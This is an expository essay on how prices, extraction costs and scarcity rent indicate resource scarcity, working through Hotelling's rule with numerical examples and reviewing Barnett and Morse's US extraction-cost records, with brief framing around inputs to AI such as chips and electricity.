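# Prices as indicators of resource scarcity, from Hotelling's rule to the markets for AI inputs

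## What it means for a price to show scarcity

Resource economics studies materials, fuels, land and other inputs that nature supplies in limited amounts. One of its oldest questions is how to tell when such an input is running short. Economists have mostly looked at prices and costs, reasoning that if copper gets harder to obtain, somebody will have to pay more for it.

Economists worried about resource scarcity before they had the statistics to test for it. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would outrun food, and Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more expensive coal would undermine the British economy. Petroleum soon replaced coal in many uses, as Krautkraemer (2005) recounts in *Economics of Natural Resource Scarcity*. In 1931 Harold Hotelling worked out how the price of a fixed stock should rise over time. In 1963 Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse published a long record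 of US extraction costs, most of which had fallen since 1870, which went against the pessimists. The question of scarcity has now come up again for artificial intelligence (AI), whose developers need fast-growing quantities of processors, memory chips, electricity and training data. If a shortage of one of these inputs were about to hold AI back, the input's price might rise first. But it might not, mostly for reasons economists found while debating coal and copper.

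### Physical and economic scarcity

Physical scarcity concerns how much of a resource exists. People usually measure it by dividing reserves by yearly consumption to estimate how many years' supply remains. This measure is flawed because, as Fisher (1977) explains in *On Measures of Natural Resource Scarcity*, reserves are only the known amounts that companies can profitably recover at current prices, so a discovery or a better technique adds to them. Even for coal, which is easier to survey than oil or most metals, the estimate depends on rather arbitrary limits on how thin a seam can be and how much soil can cover it.

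Oil shows how badly dividing reserves by annual consumption can mislead. By Krautkraemer's figures, the world had 1,009 billion barrels of proved reserves at the end of 1990 and consumed about 250 billion over the next ten years. Subtraction leaves about 760 billion, but proved reserves at the end of 2000 were 1,046 billion, in part because computers and directional drilling had made exploration cheaper and let companies extract more from old fields. In a chapter of *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered*, edited by Smith (1979), Joseph Stiglitz concluded that reserves are an economic concept, not a geological one. On his account, the useful quantity is how much producers could extract at the prices that will prevail once supply has shrunk, which nobody can look up.

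Economic scarcity concerns what people must give up to get one more unit. Fisher's one essential requirement for a measure of it was that it sum up both the direct and the indirect sacrifice. The direct sacrifice is the labour and capital used to mine a tonne of ore today. The indirect sacrifice is the use that somebody could have made of the same tonne later. Economic scarcity can differ from physical scarcity. Ordinary rock holds a nearly limitless amount of many metals, but extracting them would cost more than almost anybody would pay, while a rare mineral that no one wants is not economically scarce.

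### Three indicators and one mine

Economists have used three measures of economic scarcity. Unit extraction cost is the labour, or labour and capital, that producers use to get one unit out. Real price is the market price after removing inflation. Scarcity rent is the market price minus the marginal cost of extraction, that is, minus the cost of the last unit extracted; the literature also calls it net price, royalty or user cost. One equation ties them together:

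price = marginal extraction cost + scarcity rent

Competition pushes price down to marginal cost in most markets, but the price of ore stays above the marginal cost of extracting it, because an owner who sells a tonne today loses the chance to sell it later and wants payment for that too. This extra payment is called scarcity rent, and it exists because the ore does not grow back. It is separate from the extra income that a rich mine earns over a poor one, which would exist even if the ore grew back every year, as David Ricardo argued for farmland.

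A hypothetical mine shows how far the three can diverge. It is one of many identical mines, so no owner can set the price. It has a rich ore that costs $20 a tonne to extract and a poor ore that costs $60. Buyers can also buy a substitute in any quantity at $100. Economists call this a backstop technology, and its cost caps the price of the metal. The rich ore lasts 20 years, the poor ore another 20, and the interest rate is 5%.

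The calculation follows a two-deposit case in Fisher and works backwards from the end. In year 40 the price reaches $100, so the last tonne of poor ore earns a rent of $40. Under Hotelling's rule, the rent on a given ore grows at the rate of interest, so when the poor ore came into use 20 years earlier, its rent was $15 and the metal sold for $75. The price cannot jump at the changeover, because any owner who saw a jump coming would wait and sell after it. The last tonne of rich ore therefore also sells for $75 and earns a rent of $55. Discounting that rent over 20 years at the rate of interest gives an opening rent of $21.

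| Moment | Unit extraction cost | Scarcity rent | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | $20 | $21 | $41 |
| Year 20, last of the rich ore | $20 | $55 | $75 |
| Year 20, first of the poor ore | $60 | $15 | $75 |
| Year 40, last of the poor ore | $60 | $40 | $100 |
| After year 40, substitute only | $100 | none | $100 |

For 20 years miners use up the best ore while the extraction cost stays the same. Then, on a single day, the cost triples and the rent falls by almost three quarters, but the price does not change. When all the ore is gone the rent is zero, so anyone who measured scarcity by rent would have to conclude that the metal was abundant. Cost would be even more misleading if better machinery reduced the cost of the rich ore from $20 to $15 over the first two decades. The price would still climb to $75, but an observer with only the cost figures would report that the metal was becoming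 more plentiful.

Fisher pointed out that in practice costs normally climb as a deposit empties, because shafts go deeper and oil wells lose pressure. He thought a cost that stays low right up to exhaustion was more likely in simplified models than in reality. Extraction cost can also overstate scarcity. Krautkraemer noted, for example, that it can rise while new substitutes are taking over most of a material's uses. Hardly anyone can observe rent, because owners seldom sell ore in the ground separately from everything else on the site. The economists Brown and Field compared the three measures for Smith's volume and concluded that each has flaws. All three also leave out damage to air and water that nobody pays for.

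Unlike the mine's figures, which are in constant dollars, actual price records include inflation, and over decades the difference is large. To get a real price, statisticians divide the recorded price by a general price index, called the deflator. If a metal goes from $41 to $60 while the index doubles, its real price falls from $41 to $30. A poor deflator can create a false trend. If the index overstates inflation by one percentage point a year, a steady real price will appear to have fallen by about two fifths after 50 years.

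### Why a price can move before the limit arrives

Extraction cost depends on conditions in the mine today, while the market price also depends on what owners and buyers expect. CCCOnline's *Reading*, a college text on natural resources, gives the example of someone who owns an oil deposit in Wyoming and expects the price of oil to rise by 15% a year. If other investments pay 5%, the owner does better to wait, because oil left in the ground gains 15% a year in value. When many owners reason like this, less oil comes to market and today's price rises until the further increase they expect is no better than the return elsewhere. Buyers who fear a shortage also raise today's price by stocking up, even if production hasn't changed.

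A price can, in principle, signal scarcity decades ahead, but the signal can be weak. Suppose surveyors of the hypothetical mine find in year 0 that the poor ore will last 10 years instead of 20. Ignoring the slightly slower sales that a higher price would cause, today's price rises from $41 to $44. Losing half of the later supply raises the price by less than 10% because the loss is 20 years away and is discounted at the interest rate. Commodity prices often move that much for reasons unrelated to geology.

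Expectations can also be wrong. Krautkraemer observed that forecasts of petroleum supply had persistently overestimated the future price of oil and underestimated production. A price based partly on such forecasts will reflect their errors, so its reliance on expectations makes it an unreliable indicator of scarcity as well as an early one.

### Binding constraints and shadow prices

A shortage of an input limits output only if the constraint is binding, meaning that one more unit of the input would raise output. If a bakery has enough oven space for 100 loaves an hour but only enough flour for 80, flour is the binding constraint, and another oven would add no output, whatever ovens cost. The shadow price of an input is the value of the extra output that one more unit would allow. Here, the shadow price of oven space is zero, and that of flour is the value of the extra bread. If the bakery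 had enough flour for 120 loaves, oven space would become the binding constraint and the shadow price of flour would fall to zero. Scarcity rent is also a shadow price. In Fisher's model, it equals the present value of the future profit an owner loses when one unit leaves the stock.

If bakers can buy all the flour they want at the going price, they will keep buying until another sack is worth just what it costs. The market price then equals the shadow price. The two can differ when the law caps the price, a seller rations customers, or a contract fixed the price years ago. A baker may pay $1 for flour under an old contract, be unable to get any more, and be willing to pay $4 for it. The recorded price of $1 would then not reflect the shortage.

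The opposite mistake is to treat any costly input as the one that holds output back. When producers can partly substitute one input for another, one more unit of almost anything they pay for will raise output slightly, so a price above zero proves only that the input is not free. The main constraint is the input whose shortage reduces output most. Development economists address this problem for whole countries with growth diagnostics, which Santos and Hani (2021) apply to skills in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*. In this method, the most binding constraint is the one whose removal would raise growth most, and analysts can identify it only by comparing an input with the others it works alongside.

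Their example also shows why counting quantities is not enough. Average schooling in the developing world rose from 2 years in 1950 to 7 in 2010, yet in most regions incomes did not catch up with those of rich countries. Skills may never have been the binding constraint, or the schools may have produced few skills. In six of ten countries surveyed, at least half of the young adults who had finished primary school could not read a few sentences without help. Data on years of schooling cannot distinguish between these explanations. Santos and Hani note that firms that lack skilled workers have to bid up those workers' pay, which gives an analyst a reason to look at wages as well as enrolment.

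### Fixed stocks and capacity that takes time to build

Stiglitz imagined a layman saying that if we run out of corn, we can grow more, but if we run out of a natural resource, there is nothing to be done. Stiglitz found this incomplete and listed the other conditions for a real resource problem. The supply must be small relative to current use, and users must be unable to renew or recycle the resource. Production must require it, with no substitute available now or after further research, and there must be little room left to use it more efficiently. Few materials meet every condition. Even the stock of copper ore, which seems fixed, grew in effect when a new refining method let companies extract metal from material that earlier miners had thrown away.

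An ore body differs in kind from a factory. Fisher quotes the economist Michael Common, who argues that people could rebuild the world's entire capital stock if they had labour and natural resources, but that no amount of labour and equipment could recreate the fossil fuels. A chip factory is part of the capital stock. Chip output is limited this year and next because a new plant takes years to build, but the limit can rise after that.

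A high price means different things for computing machines and for ores. Suppose a machine costs $10 a day to run, and its owner needs another $15 a day to recover the purchase price over its life. Competition should hold the daily rental near $25. Demand then surges, no new machines can arrive for two years, and the rental rises to $60. The machine's quasi-rent, which is what it earns above its running cost, rises from $15 to $50. Customers pay the extra $35 to avoid waiting for new machines, even though no resource has run out, and this extra return leads investors to order more. When the new machines arrive, the rental falls back towards $25, and it can fall as far as $10 if investors have ordered too many. If geology caused the same rise in the price of an ore, the increase could last until a substitute took over.

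The queue may not be temporary. The price will stay high if demand grows as fast as the number of factories, or if the factories depend on something that nobody can expand, such as a site with enough electric power. Today's price is not enough to tell whether the shortage will last, but the price for later delivery may help. Many inputs have both a spot price, for immediate delivery, and a contract price, for delivery over a later period. If the spot price is far above the price for delivery in three years, buyers and sellers probably expect the queue to clear. If both are high, they expect the shortage to last, though they may be mistaken.

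### A test for an indicator

Brown and Field wanted an index that would register scarcity accurately when it occurs. A fuller test would require an indicator to rise when a limit is near, to do so early enough for somebody to act, and not to rise when no limit is near.

Extraction cost in the invented mine fails the first requirement for 20 years because it does not change while the rich ore runs out. Silver's price failed the second requirement by giving a false alarm. In Krautkraemer's table, its real price quadrupled between 1970 and 1980 but was below its 1970 level by 1990, so anyone who had taken the rise as a sign of approaching exhaustion would have been wrong within the decade. The two requirements conflict because a lower threshold for alarm catches more real shortages but also produces more false alarms. Ecologists face the same trade-off. GreenFacts' *Criteria for Effective Ecological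 Indicators*, a list from the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, requires an indicator to be sensitive enough to detect important changes but not so sensitive that natural variability hides them.

How early a price must warn of a shortage depends on how long the remedy takes. Six months' notice is plenty for a bakery short of flour, but nearly useless to a chip buyer if a new factory takes three years. Showing that an indicator works requires a record of both the shortages that occurred and the price rises that weren't followed by shortages, not just one successful warning.

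## Why theory says the price of an exhaustible resource should rise

Harold Hotelling opened *The Economics of Exhaustible Resources* (1931) by noting that many people felt minerals and timber were too cheap and that selfish owners were using them up too fast. This complaint came from the American conservation movement, which was strongest between 1890 and 1920 (Gaudet, 2007, *Natural Resource Economics under the Rule of Hotelling*). Hotelling pointed out that monopolies were spreading through the same industries, and a monopolist sells too little and charges too much. The same ore could hardly be both too cheap and too expensive, so economists needed to work out how fast a mine should be emptied. Existing theory couldn't tell them, because it described industries that could maintain a steady output indefinitely.

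Hotelling may have brought in the conservationists as an afterthought. Missemer, Gaspard and Ferreira da Cunha (2022), in *From Depreciation to Exhaustible Resources*, studied his papers at Columbia University and found that he started from accounting. In the autumn of 1924 he finished an article on depreciation, the loss of value of a machine as it ages. By December he was telling his directors at Stanford's Food Research Institute that he had moved on to "exhaustible assets", a field he thought unexplored. Drafts of the introduction from as late as December 1929 still did not mention conservation. On this evidence, his first question was what a mine is worth. The answer depends on how fast the owner will empty the mine, so accountants and conservationists need the same calculation.

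### Selling now or selling later

Suppose an owner has one tonne of ore that costs c to extract in any year. If the owner sells it today at price p(0), the profit is p(0) − c. If the owner invests that profit at a continuously compounded interest rate r, it grows to (p(0) − c)e^(rt) after t years, where e is about 2.718. If the owner instead sells the ore in year t, the profit is p(t) − c.

If waiting pays better, owners hold ore back, like the oil owner in Wyoming, until today's price has risen enough to remove the advantage. If selling now pays better, they rush to sell and today's price drops. Ore reaches the market in both years only when the two choices pay the same:

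p(t) − c = (p(0) − c)e^(rt)

Under Hotelling's rule, the scarcity rent, which is the price minus the extraction cost, rises at the rate of interest. If the price is $49.40 and the extraction cost is $20, the rent today is $29.40. At 5% interest, compounded continuously, the rent has to reach about $48.50 after ten years, which makes the price $68.50. The rent grows by 65% but the price by only 39%, because the extraction cost stays at $20.

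*On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule* (Livernois 2009) describes the rule as a condition of arbitrage over time. Gaudet explains that ore in the ground, unlike a machine, is an asset that produces nothing, so its owner's only return is the rise in its value. If that return is below the rate of interest, the owner would do better to sell the ore and buy a bond.

Hotelling argued in one sentence that a mine owner does not care whether he gets a given net price now or the same sum with interest later, so it is "not unreasonable" to expect the net price to rise at the rate of interest. He also derived the formula by asking which schedule of extraction gives society the most value when future value is discounted at the rate of interest. Under the best schedule, nobody could add value by moving a tonne from one year to another, so the discounted net price must be the same in every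 year. Competition among well-informed owners would lead to the same schedule, and so would not use up minerals too fast.

Hotelling did not treat this result as a case for leaving mining unregulated. In an oilfield, several landowners may own land above the same pool, and whoever leaves oil in the ground loses it to the neighbours. The owner then cannot choose to sell later, so the derivation fails at its first step. He described large numbers of derricks going up overnight along property lines, at $50,000 or more each, when fewer wells and slower pumping would have been cheaper.

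Khabarov, Smirnov and Obersteiner (2023) argue in *A note on the logical inconsistency of the Hotelling Rule* that the derivation itself fails. They object that it starts from the question of when an owner should sell but ends with a price at which the owner is indifferent between all schedules, so the question has no answer. They also object that it leaves out the buyers. They reject the planner's version too, because nobody pays the planner's shadow price, and would keep the rule only as an assumption.

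The objection holds for a single owner. It is weaker for the market as a whole, because Hotelling included the buyers in his second equation, which requires their purchases over the years to add up to the stock. That fixes how much all the owners together sell each year, though not which of them sells it. Perhaps a more serious gap is that owners must know the price decades ahead, and the derivation does not explain how they would.

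### How the stock and the last price set the first one

The rule gives the rate at which the rent grows but not its starting level. Calculating that level also requires knowing how much ore there is and the price at which buyers would stop buying it.

Suppose buyers want 100 − p tonnes a year, so at $100 they buy nothing. Extraction costs $20 a tonne and interest is 5%. The last tonne should sell just as the price reaches $100. If the ore ran out at a lower price, someone could have gained by keeping a tonne back, and any ore left over at $100 would find no buyer. The final rent is therefore $80, and the rent T years earlier is 80e^(−0.05T). Adding up each year's purchases gives the stock that lasts exactly T years:

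stock = 80T − 1,600(1 − e^(−0.05T))

The first term is the amount buyers would purchase if the price stayed at the extraction cost of $20 throughout. The second is the amount they forgo because the price is higher. A stock of about 589 tonnes lasts 20 years and one of about 1,157 tonnes lasts 30.

| Year | Price with 589 tonnes | Sales that year | Price with 1,157 tonnes | Sales that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
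| 0 | $49.40 | 50.6 | $37.90 | 62.1 |
| 10 | $68.50 | 31.5 | $49.40 | 50.6 |
| 20 | $100 | 0 | $68.50 | 31.5 |
| 30 | none left | none | $100 | 0 |

Sales are yearly rates in tonnes. The larger stock is nearly twice the smaller, yet its opening price is only 23% lower. By year 10, buyers have reduced it to 589 tonnes, and from then on its price follows the smaller stock's price path with a ten-year delay.

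Any other opening price would give owners a reason to change when they sell. If the price of the 589 tonnes started at $40 and the rent grew at 5%, buyers would use up the ore in 11 years. The price would have reached only $55, with people still willing to pay up to $100. An owner who foresaw this would hold ore back, which would push today's price above $40. If the price started at $60, it would reach $100 in under 14 years with about 280 tonnes unsold, and the owners of those tonnes would wish they had cut their price earlier.

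The starting price depends on the interest rate as much as on the amount of ore. If the rate were 10% instead of 5%, the price with 589 tonnes would start at $37.60, and the ore would run out in about 15 years. The starting price is almost the same with 1,157 tonnes at 5%, so someone who saw only a price of about $38 could not tell whether ore was plentiful or the interest rate was high.

Hotelling's own example was simpler, with no extraction cost and a top price of 5, but he used it to show that such a problem has only one exhaustion date. He also noted that if some buyers would pay any price, however high, there may be no exhaustion date, because mining can go on forever at an ever slower rate.

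### A price that falls before it rises

So far the extraction cost has stayed put. In practice miners get better equipment. Suppose the cost starts at $40 a tonne and falls by 2% a year, while the rent starts at $10 and grows by 5% a year as the rule requires:

p = 40e^(−0.02t) + 10e^(0.05t)

Here the opening rent of $10 is simply an assumption. In a full model the stock and the demand would determine it, as before.

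| Year | Extraction cost | Scarcity rent | Price | Rent as share of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40.00 | $10.00 | $50.00 | 20% |
| 7 | $34.80 | $14.20 | $49.00 | 29% |
| 13 | $30.80 | $19.20 | $50.00 | 38% |
| 20 | $26.80 | $27.20 | $54.00 | 50% |
| 30 | $22.00 | $44.80 | $66.80 | 67% |

The price falls slowly for almost seven years, then rises, and after 13 years it is back where it began. By then the rent has nearly doubled, but someone watching only the price would have seen little sign of it. The price of a resource can therefore fall while the resource becomes scarcer.

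In Gaudet's general formula, the growth rate of the price is the interest rate times the rent's share of the price, minus the rate of cost decline times the cost's share. At the start that is 5% times 0.2 minus 2% times 0.8, so the price falls by 0.6% a year. It starts to rise once the rent makes up two sevenths of the price. If costs fell by 4% a year instead of 2%, the turn would come much later, after 13 years, with the price at about $43. The price would return to $50 about 25 years after the start.

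The result is a U-shaped price path, and Margaret Slade reported in 1982 that many mineral prices had roughly that shape. Gaudet adds that falling costs cannot keep a price flat or falling for ever, since the cost shrinks towards nothing and rent comes to make up most of the price. That is true, but it is not much use without a date for when the price will start to rise. Because hardly anyone can observe the rent, a defender of the theory can describe almost any falling price as the first part of a U.

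### Costs that rise as the stock shrinks

Few economists followed up any of this for 40 years. By Hotelling's account, the *Economic Journal* had rejected the paper because the mathematics was too hard. Interest revived after the 1972 report *Limits to Growth* predicted catastrophe unless economic growth slowed sharply, and after the 1973 oil embargo. The main complications to the theory date from those years. The works cited in *Hotelling's "Economics of Exhaustible Resources"* (Devarajan and Fisher, 1981) include three papers from 1976: Robert Solow and Frederic Wan on extraction costs, Joseph Stiglitz on monopoly and Geoffrey Heal on the backstop technology.

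Solow and Wan accounted for miners usually taking the easy ore first. Each tonne extracted today leaves slightly worse ore for tomorrow. An owner who leaves a tonne in the ground therefore gets both a higher rent later and lower extraction costs in the meantime. Together these gains must match the interest rate, so the rent can grow more slowly than interest.

With a rent of $30 and interest at 5%, an owner needs $1.50 a year to make waiting worthwhile. If leaving the tonne in place saves $0.50 a year in later costs, the rent only has to rise by $1. The market price still rises by $1.50, because the extraction cost rises by the other $0.50. In Gaudet's equations the two effects cancel exactly, so the formula for price growth is the same as it was without depletion. This supports using price as an indicator, because either the rent or the extraction cost alone would understate the increase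 in scarcity. If extraction costs reach the highest price anyone will pay while ore remains, owners abandon it, and by then the rent has fallen to zero.

The same thing happens across separate deposits. In the earlier example of a mine with rich and poor ore, the rent on the ore in use grew by an average of less than 2% a year over the 40 years, because it dropped sharply when the mine switched from one ore to the other.

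Oil and coal are used up when burned, but copper in a wire stays useful for decades. The more copper buyers already have in service, the less they will pay for another tonne. Gaudet describes a case, from a 1981 paper by David Levhari and Robert Pindyck, in which the market price falls continuously while the rent on the ore rises at the rate of interest. This requires that the metal never wear out, that demand not grow, and that slower mining cost less per tonne. In real markets, metal wears out and demand grows, so the price should eventually rise after falling.

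### New discoveries

In the first worked example, 170 tonnes remain in year 10 and the price has reached $68.50. If prospectors then unexpectedly find another 418 tonnes, the stock returns to its original 589 tonnes and the price drops at once to its original $49.40. A comparison of year 0 with year 10 would show no change, even though the rent followed Hotelling's rule every day except the day of the discovery.

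Owners know that discoveries happen, though, and will allow for them. *Optimal Exploration of an Exhaustible Resource with Stochastic Discoveries* (Ekeland, Schlenker and colleagues, 2022) solves a model of this behavior that Kenneth Arrow and Sheldon Chang set up in 1982. The model has a known stock, which costs nothing to extract, and a limited area of unexplored ground with randomly scattered deposits. Exploring costs a fixed amount per unit of area. The best plan is to use the known stock until it falls to a critical level, explore until a deposit is found, and then stop exploring again.

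The price rises at the rate of interest between searches and can jump up or down during one. If the explorers find a deposit almost immediately, the price falls. If they have to search a large area first, the price rises despite the discovery, because so little unexplored ground is left. The price jumps up one last time when there is no ground left to explore.

On average across all possible outcomes, the price still rises at the rate of interest. But Ekeland and colleagues prove that while some ground remains unexplored, the expected rise is no faster than interest and generally slower, because that average leaves out the final jump. Suppose the price is $50, interest is 5%, and each year there is a 5% chance that the last ground proves empty and the price doubles to $100. Otherwise the price stays at $50. The expected price next year is $52.50, a rise of exactly 5%, so owners are content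 to wait. Yet the price has about an even chance of staying at $50 for 14 years. A statistician who had only those 14 years of data would reject Hotelling's rule, even though every owner had been following it.

The price may therefore give no early warning, since it can stay flat until the scarcity is already known. Known reserves are no better as a warning. In the model, exploration starts when known reserves fall to a critical level. That level rises as the unexplored area shrinks, because owners want larger reserves when there is less left to find, so known reserves at the start of a search are larger when the resource is scarcer. Ekeland and colleagues note that the world's oil reserves rose from 30 to 50 years' production between 1980 and 2019. In their model, such a rise would not by itself be reassuring.

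### Monopoly

If a single owner controls all the ore, selling another tonne lowers the price of every other tonne sold that year. The owner therefore considers marginal revenue, the amount the extra tonne adds to total receipts, rather than price. Hotelling showed that a monopolist sets output so that marginal revenue, less extraction cost, grows at the rate of interest.

If one owner held all 589 tonnes in the first example, the price would start at $68.80 instead of the $49.40 under competition, and the ore would last 30 years instead of 20. The price would also rise more slowly, and from about year 13 it would be lower than under competition because the monopolist would still have more ore to sell. Hotelling had this in mind when he warned that absolute bans on production might help people who wanted high prices for their own profit.

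In a competitive market with the same buyers and costs, a price of $68.80 would mean that only about 170 tonnes remained. An observer who did not know about the monopoly would therefore underestimate the stock by more than two thirds. This error disappears when extraction is free and marginal revenue is a constant fraction of the price. In that case, under Gaudet's version of the equation, taken from Stiglitz, the monopolist's price follows the competitive path exactly.

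### A substitute at a known cost

Buyers in the first example stopped buying ore when its price reached $100. A backstop technology, which can supply a perfect substitute in any quantity at a fixed price, makes them switch earlier. Suppose the substitute is available at $70. No one will pay more than that for the ore, so its final rent is $50 instead of $80, and all the earlier rents are lower too. The ore's price now starts at $45.50, and the 589 tonnes run out after about 13 and a half years. Buyers are still taking 30 tonnes a year at that point, and they then buy the same amount of the substitute.

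A technology that nobody will use for 13 years has lowered today's price by 8%. The lower price correctly reflects scarcity, because a good substitute makes the ore less scarce in the economic sense. If research cut the substitute's cost to $20, the rent would vanish and the ore in the ground would be worth nothing, however little of it there was.

Suppose the substitute does not exist, but owners believe in it until the last tonne is gone. The price climbs from $45.50 to $70, and buyers use the ore faster than they would have if they had known. When the ore runs out, the price jumps to $100, where demand ends. Until then, prices are the same as they would be if the owners were right, so no one could detect the mistake from the price record.

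### What Hotelling meant the model to cover

With enough of these complications, theory can produce a price that rises, falls, stays flat or fluctuates. Real prices have mostly failed to follow the simple rule, and economists have usually responded by adding complications. In *The Hotelling Rule in Non-Renewable Resource Economics*, Ferreira da Cunha and Missemer (2020) argue that economists were wrong to start from this rule, because Hotelling never designed it for minerals and fuels.

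Ferreira da Cunha and Missemer base their argument on 20 to 30 documents from 58 boxes in Hotelling's archive, including drafts and correspondence with oil engineers, according to *A century of misunderstanding of a key tool* (2020), a summary by CNRS, the French research organisation where Missemer works. Hotelling had worked out the rule by 1924, for abstract assets whose only feature was a known and limited supply. Between 1925 and 1930 he came to see that geology changed the result, because extraction becomes more expensive as a deposit empties and increasing the rate of production has its own cost. With those costs included, output can rise to a peak and then fall, as oil production often does, instead of declining from the first day as it does in the table of 589 tonnes. Ferreira da Cunha and Missemer want economists to rebuild their models from this second version.

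The published paper gives them some support. As Missemer and colleagues note, the 1931 article treats geological constraints mainly from its eighth section onward, and Hotelling said early on that he would start with simplifying assumptions and add real complications step by step. But the short passage that contains the rule is about "the owner of a mine" and units of "the mineral", and his December 1924 report to his directors already used working a mine as its example. It seems safer to conclude that he never expected the rule to fit actual minerals without those complications than that he wasn't thinking about minerals at all.

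Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to the article. The bibliographic database IDEAS lists about ten works that cite it, and none has a title that suggests a rebuttal. Ekeland and colleagues cite it alongside other surveys that found mixed evidence for the rule, but still extend Hotelling's model to petroleum and minerals.

The best answer may be Gaudet's, given 13 years before the article appeared, that the rule is a condition for equilibrium in the market for assets. On this view, if the price of a mineral does not rise at the expected rate, its owners must be getting a return in some other form, such as lower future costs. An oil company that can wait has to compare selling now with selling later, regardless of what Hotelling intended in 1924. But if economists can always add another return after seeing the data, no data can refute the rule, and it cannot be used to predict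 prices. To test it, they have to measure the other returns separately.

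## Barnett and Morse's records of extraction costs

Because few people can observe rent, Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse tested a theory older than Hotelling's, in which scarcity raises the cost of production itself. They wrote *Scarcity and Growth* (1963) for Resources for the Future, an American research institute that the Ford Foundation funded from 1952, when many people feared that postwar growth would outrun supplies of raw materials. In *The Scarcity of Resource Economics*, Norgaard (1986) still called the book the only major economic inquiry into resource scarcity. He complained that economists had treated it as proof that resources would not run short, rather than as a good first attempt.

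### From the best land to the worst

Malthus and Ricardo both expected growth to make food more expensive to produce, but for different reasons. The draft book chapter *Evolving Concerns* explains that Malthus assumed a limited area of land of similar quality. Once people farm all of it, each extra worker adds less food than the one before. Ricardo assumed that land varies in fertility and that farmers start with the best, so output per worker begins to fall as soon as they need the second-best field, long before all the land is farmed. Ricardo thought the same was true of mines.

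Barnett (1961) wrote in *The Measurement of Change in Natural Resource Economic Scarcity* that economists had repeated versions of this doctrine for about 150 years without testing it. He denied that a finite earth implies the doctrine. Adam and Eve, he wrote, "lived in a resource-limited, but not a resource-scarce, world." Ricardo's version also assumes that people know which deposits are best, use those first, and keep the same ranking when techniques change. But people used copper and tin early, iron later and the light metals last. Even when quality declines, the decline can stop at an enormous source of constant quality, such as the magnesium in seawater.

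If Malthus or Ricardo was right, a bushel of wheat or a tonne of ore should take more and more labour and capital to produce, so Barnett and Morse measured those inputs. In *Minerals Scarcity and Economic Change*, Barnett and van Muiswinkel (1980) later called labour and capital society's ultimate productive resources. The labour and capital that a mine uses cannot produce anything else.

Rent would have been a poor test of this doctrine even with good data. In a comment printed with Barnett's paper, the economist William Vickrey pointed out that if owners foresaw everything, the value of ore in the ground would rise at the rate of interest whether the ore was rare or plentiful. He also thought that rent seldom made up more than 30% of the cost of a finished mineral product. But a measure that excludes rent can detect only scarcity that makes extraction harder.

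### A strong hypothesis and a weak one

Barnett and Morse used US data from 1870 to 1957 for agriculture, minerals, forestry and commercial fishing. To calculate each sector's unit cost, they added its labour and capital, weighted by importance, and divided the total by its net output, which is output minus the fuel and materials it bought from others.

The period was a hard test for the optimists because, by Krautkraemer's account, the population grew fourfold, economic output twentyfold and the use of minerals fortyfold.

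Under the strong hypothesis, unit cost rises over time, while under the weak hypothesis it rises relative to the cost of other goods. The weak hypothesis allows for technical progress throughout the economy, which could hide the effect of poorer resources. Suppose all costs start at 100 and progress alone would halve them, but poorer ore raises the cost of minerals by half. The unit cost of minerals then falls to 75, while the cost of other goods falls to 50. The strong hypothesis fails because minerals cost less than before, but the weak hypothesis holds because their cost has risen by half relative to other goods.

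The figures below come from the indexes Krautkraemer reprints, in which 1929 equals 100. The first column covers 1870 to 1900.

| Sector | Inputs counted | 1870–1900 | 1919 | 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Labour and capital | 132 | 114 | 66 |
| Minerals | Labour and capital | 211 | 164 | 47 |
| Non-extractive economy | Labour and capital | 136 | 118 | 68 |
| Agriculture | Labour | 151 | 115 | 53 |
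| Minerals | Labour | 285 | 168 | 45 |
| Sawlogs | Labour | 59 | 108 | 90 |
| Non-extractive economy | Labour | 162 | 126 | 69 |

The labour and capital needed per unit of output fell by half in farming and by more than three quarters in minerals. Unit cost also fell in fishing, though Krautkraemer gives no index for it. Forestry was the exception, with a sawlog taking about 50% more labour in 1957 than in the late nineteenth century. The whole increase came before 1919.

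Mineral costs fell the most, although Ricardo's theory implies that they should have risen the most, since ore does not grow back. The decline also sped up. If 1885 represents the first period, mineral costs fell by about 0.7% a year until 1919 and by about 3.3% a year after that.

The weak hypothesis had slightly more support. When capital is counted as well as labour, farm costs fell exactly as fast as costs in the rest of the economy. Counting labour alone makes farming look better, because farmers were replacing workers with machinery. Relative to other goods, minerals became much cheaper, while the labour cost of sawlogs more than tripled. But Barnett's 1961 paper puts timber at only 8 or 9% of the value of extractive output in 1954, against about 60% for agriculture and 30% for minerals, so its rising cost would hardly affect a combined index.

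### What the comparison with other goods assumes

Barnett had tested the weak hypothesis in 1961, using output per worker and relative prices. Timber looked scarce on both measures, but the results for minerals conflicted. Productivity had risen faster in mining than elsewhere since the First World War, yet the price of minerals relative to other wholesale goods was about 50% higher than in 1900. Barnett suggested that the results might conflict because mines were buying more equipment and materials, which output per worker does not account for. The 1963 measure partly corrected for this by including capital and using net output.

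The comparison also requires everything except resource quality to affect both parts of the economy equally. Barnett called his assumptions "strenuous" and listed ways they could fail, including farm price supports, tax breaks for mining and cheaper transport. Growing some crops, such as tomatoes and tobacco, is also harder to mechanise than most manufacturing.

Vickrey raised another problem, which may matter more. Copper changes little from decade to decade, while cars and refrigerators improve in ways that are hard to measure. If statisticians miss some of this improvement, they understate manufacturing output and overstate its unit cost, which makes minerals look cheaper by comparison. If they missed improvement of 1% a year in other goods (an illustrative figure), the relative cost of minerals would have fallen by less than a tenth over the period instead of by more than half, and farm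 products would have become about twice as expensive relative to other goods. The strong hypothesis would still fail, because it does not depend on a comparison with manufacturing.

### Why costs fell

Barnett and Morse mainly credited technical change, along with the discovery of new deposits and a shift to more plentiful materials. If one fuel became scarce, they argued, consumers could choose among two kinds of coal, manufactured gas, natural gas, fuel oil and electricity. *Evolving Concerns* gives the example of whale oil. Hunters nearly wiped out many species of whale in the later nineteenth century, but cheap petroleum products and electricity met the needs that whale oil had served.

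All of these things happened, but unit cost combines their effects with the effect of depletion, so a falling index cannot show how much each contributed. Norgaard noted that costs can also fall if miners, not knowing where the best deposits are, start with mediocre ones and find better ones later. He cited a 1944 study of American mining by Harold Barger and Sam Schurr, who found that the oil industry had kept moving to new fields with higher output per well than the old ones. When costs fall for this reason, the decline is not evidence that technology is making up for poorer deposits, because the deposits are getting better. It is also a poor guide to future costs, because this source of savings ends once the best fields have been found.

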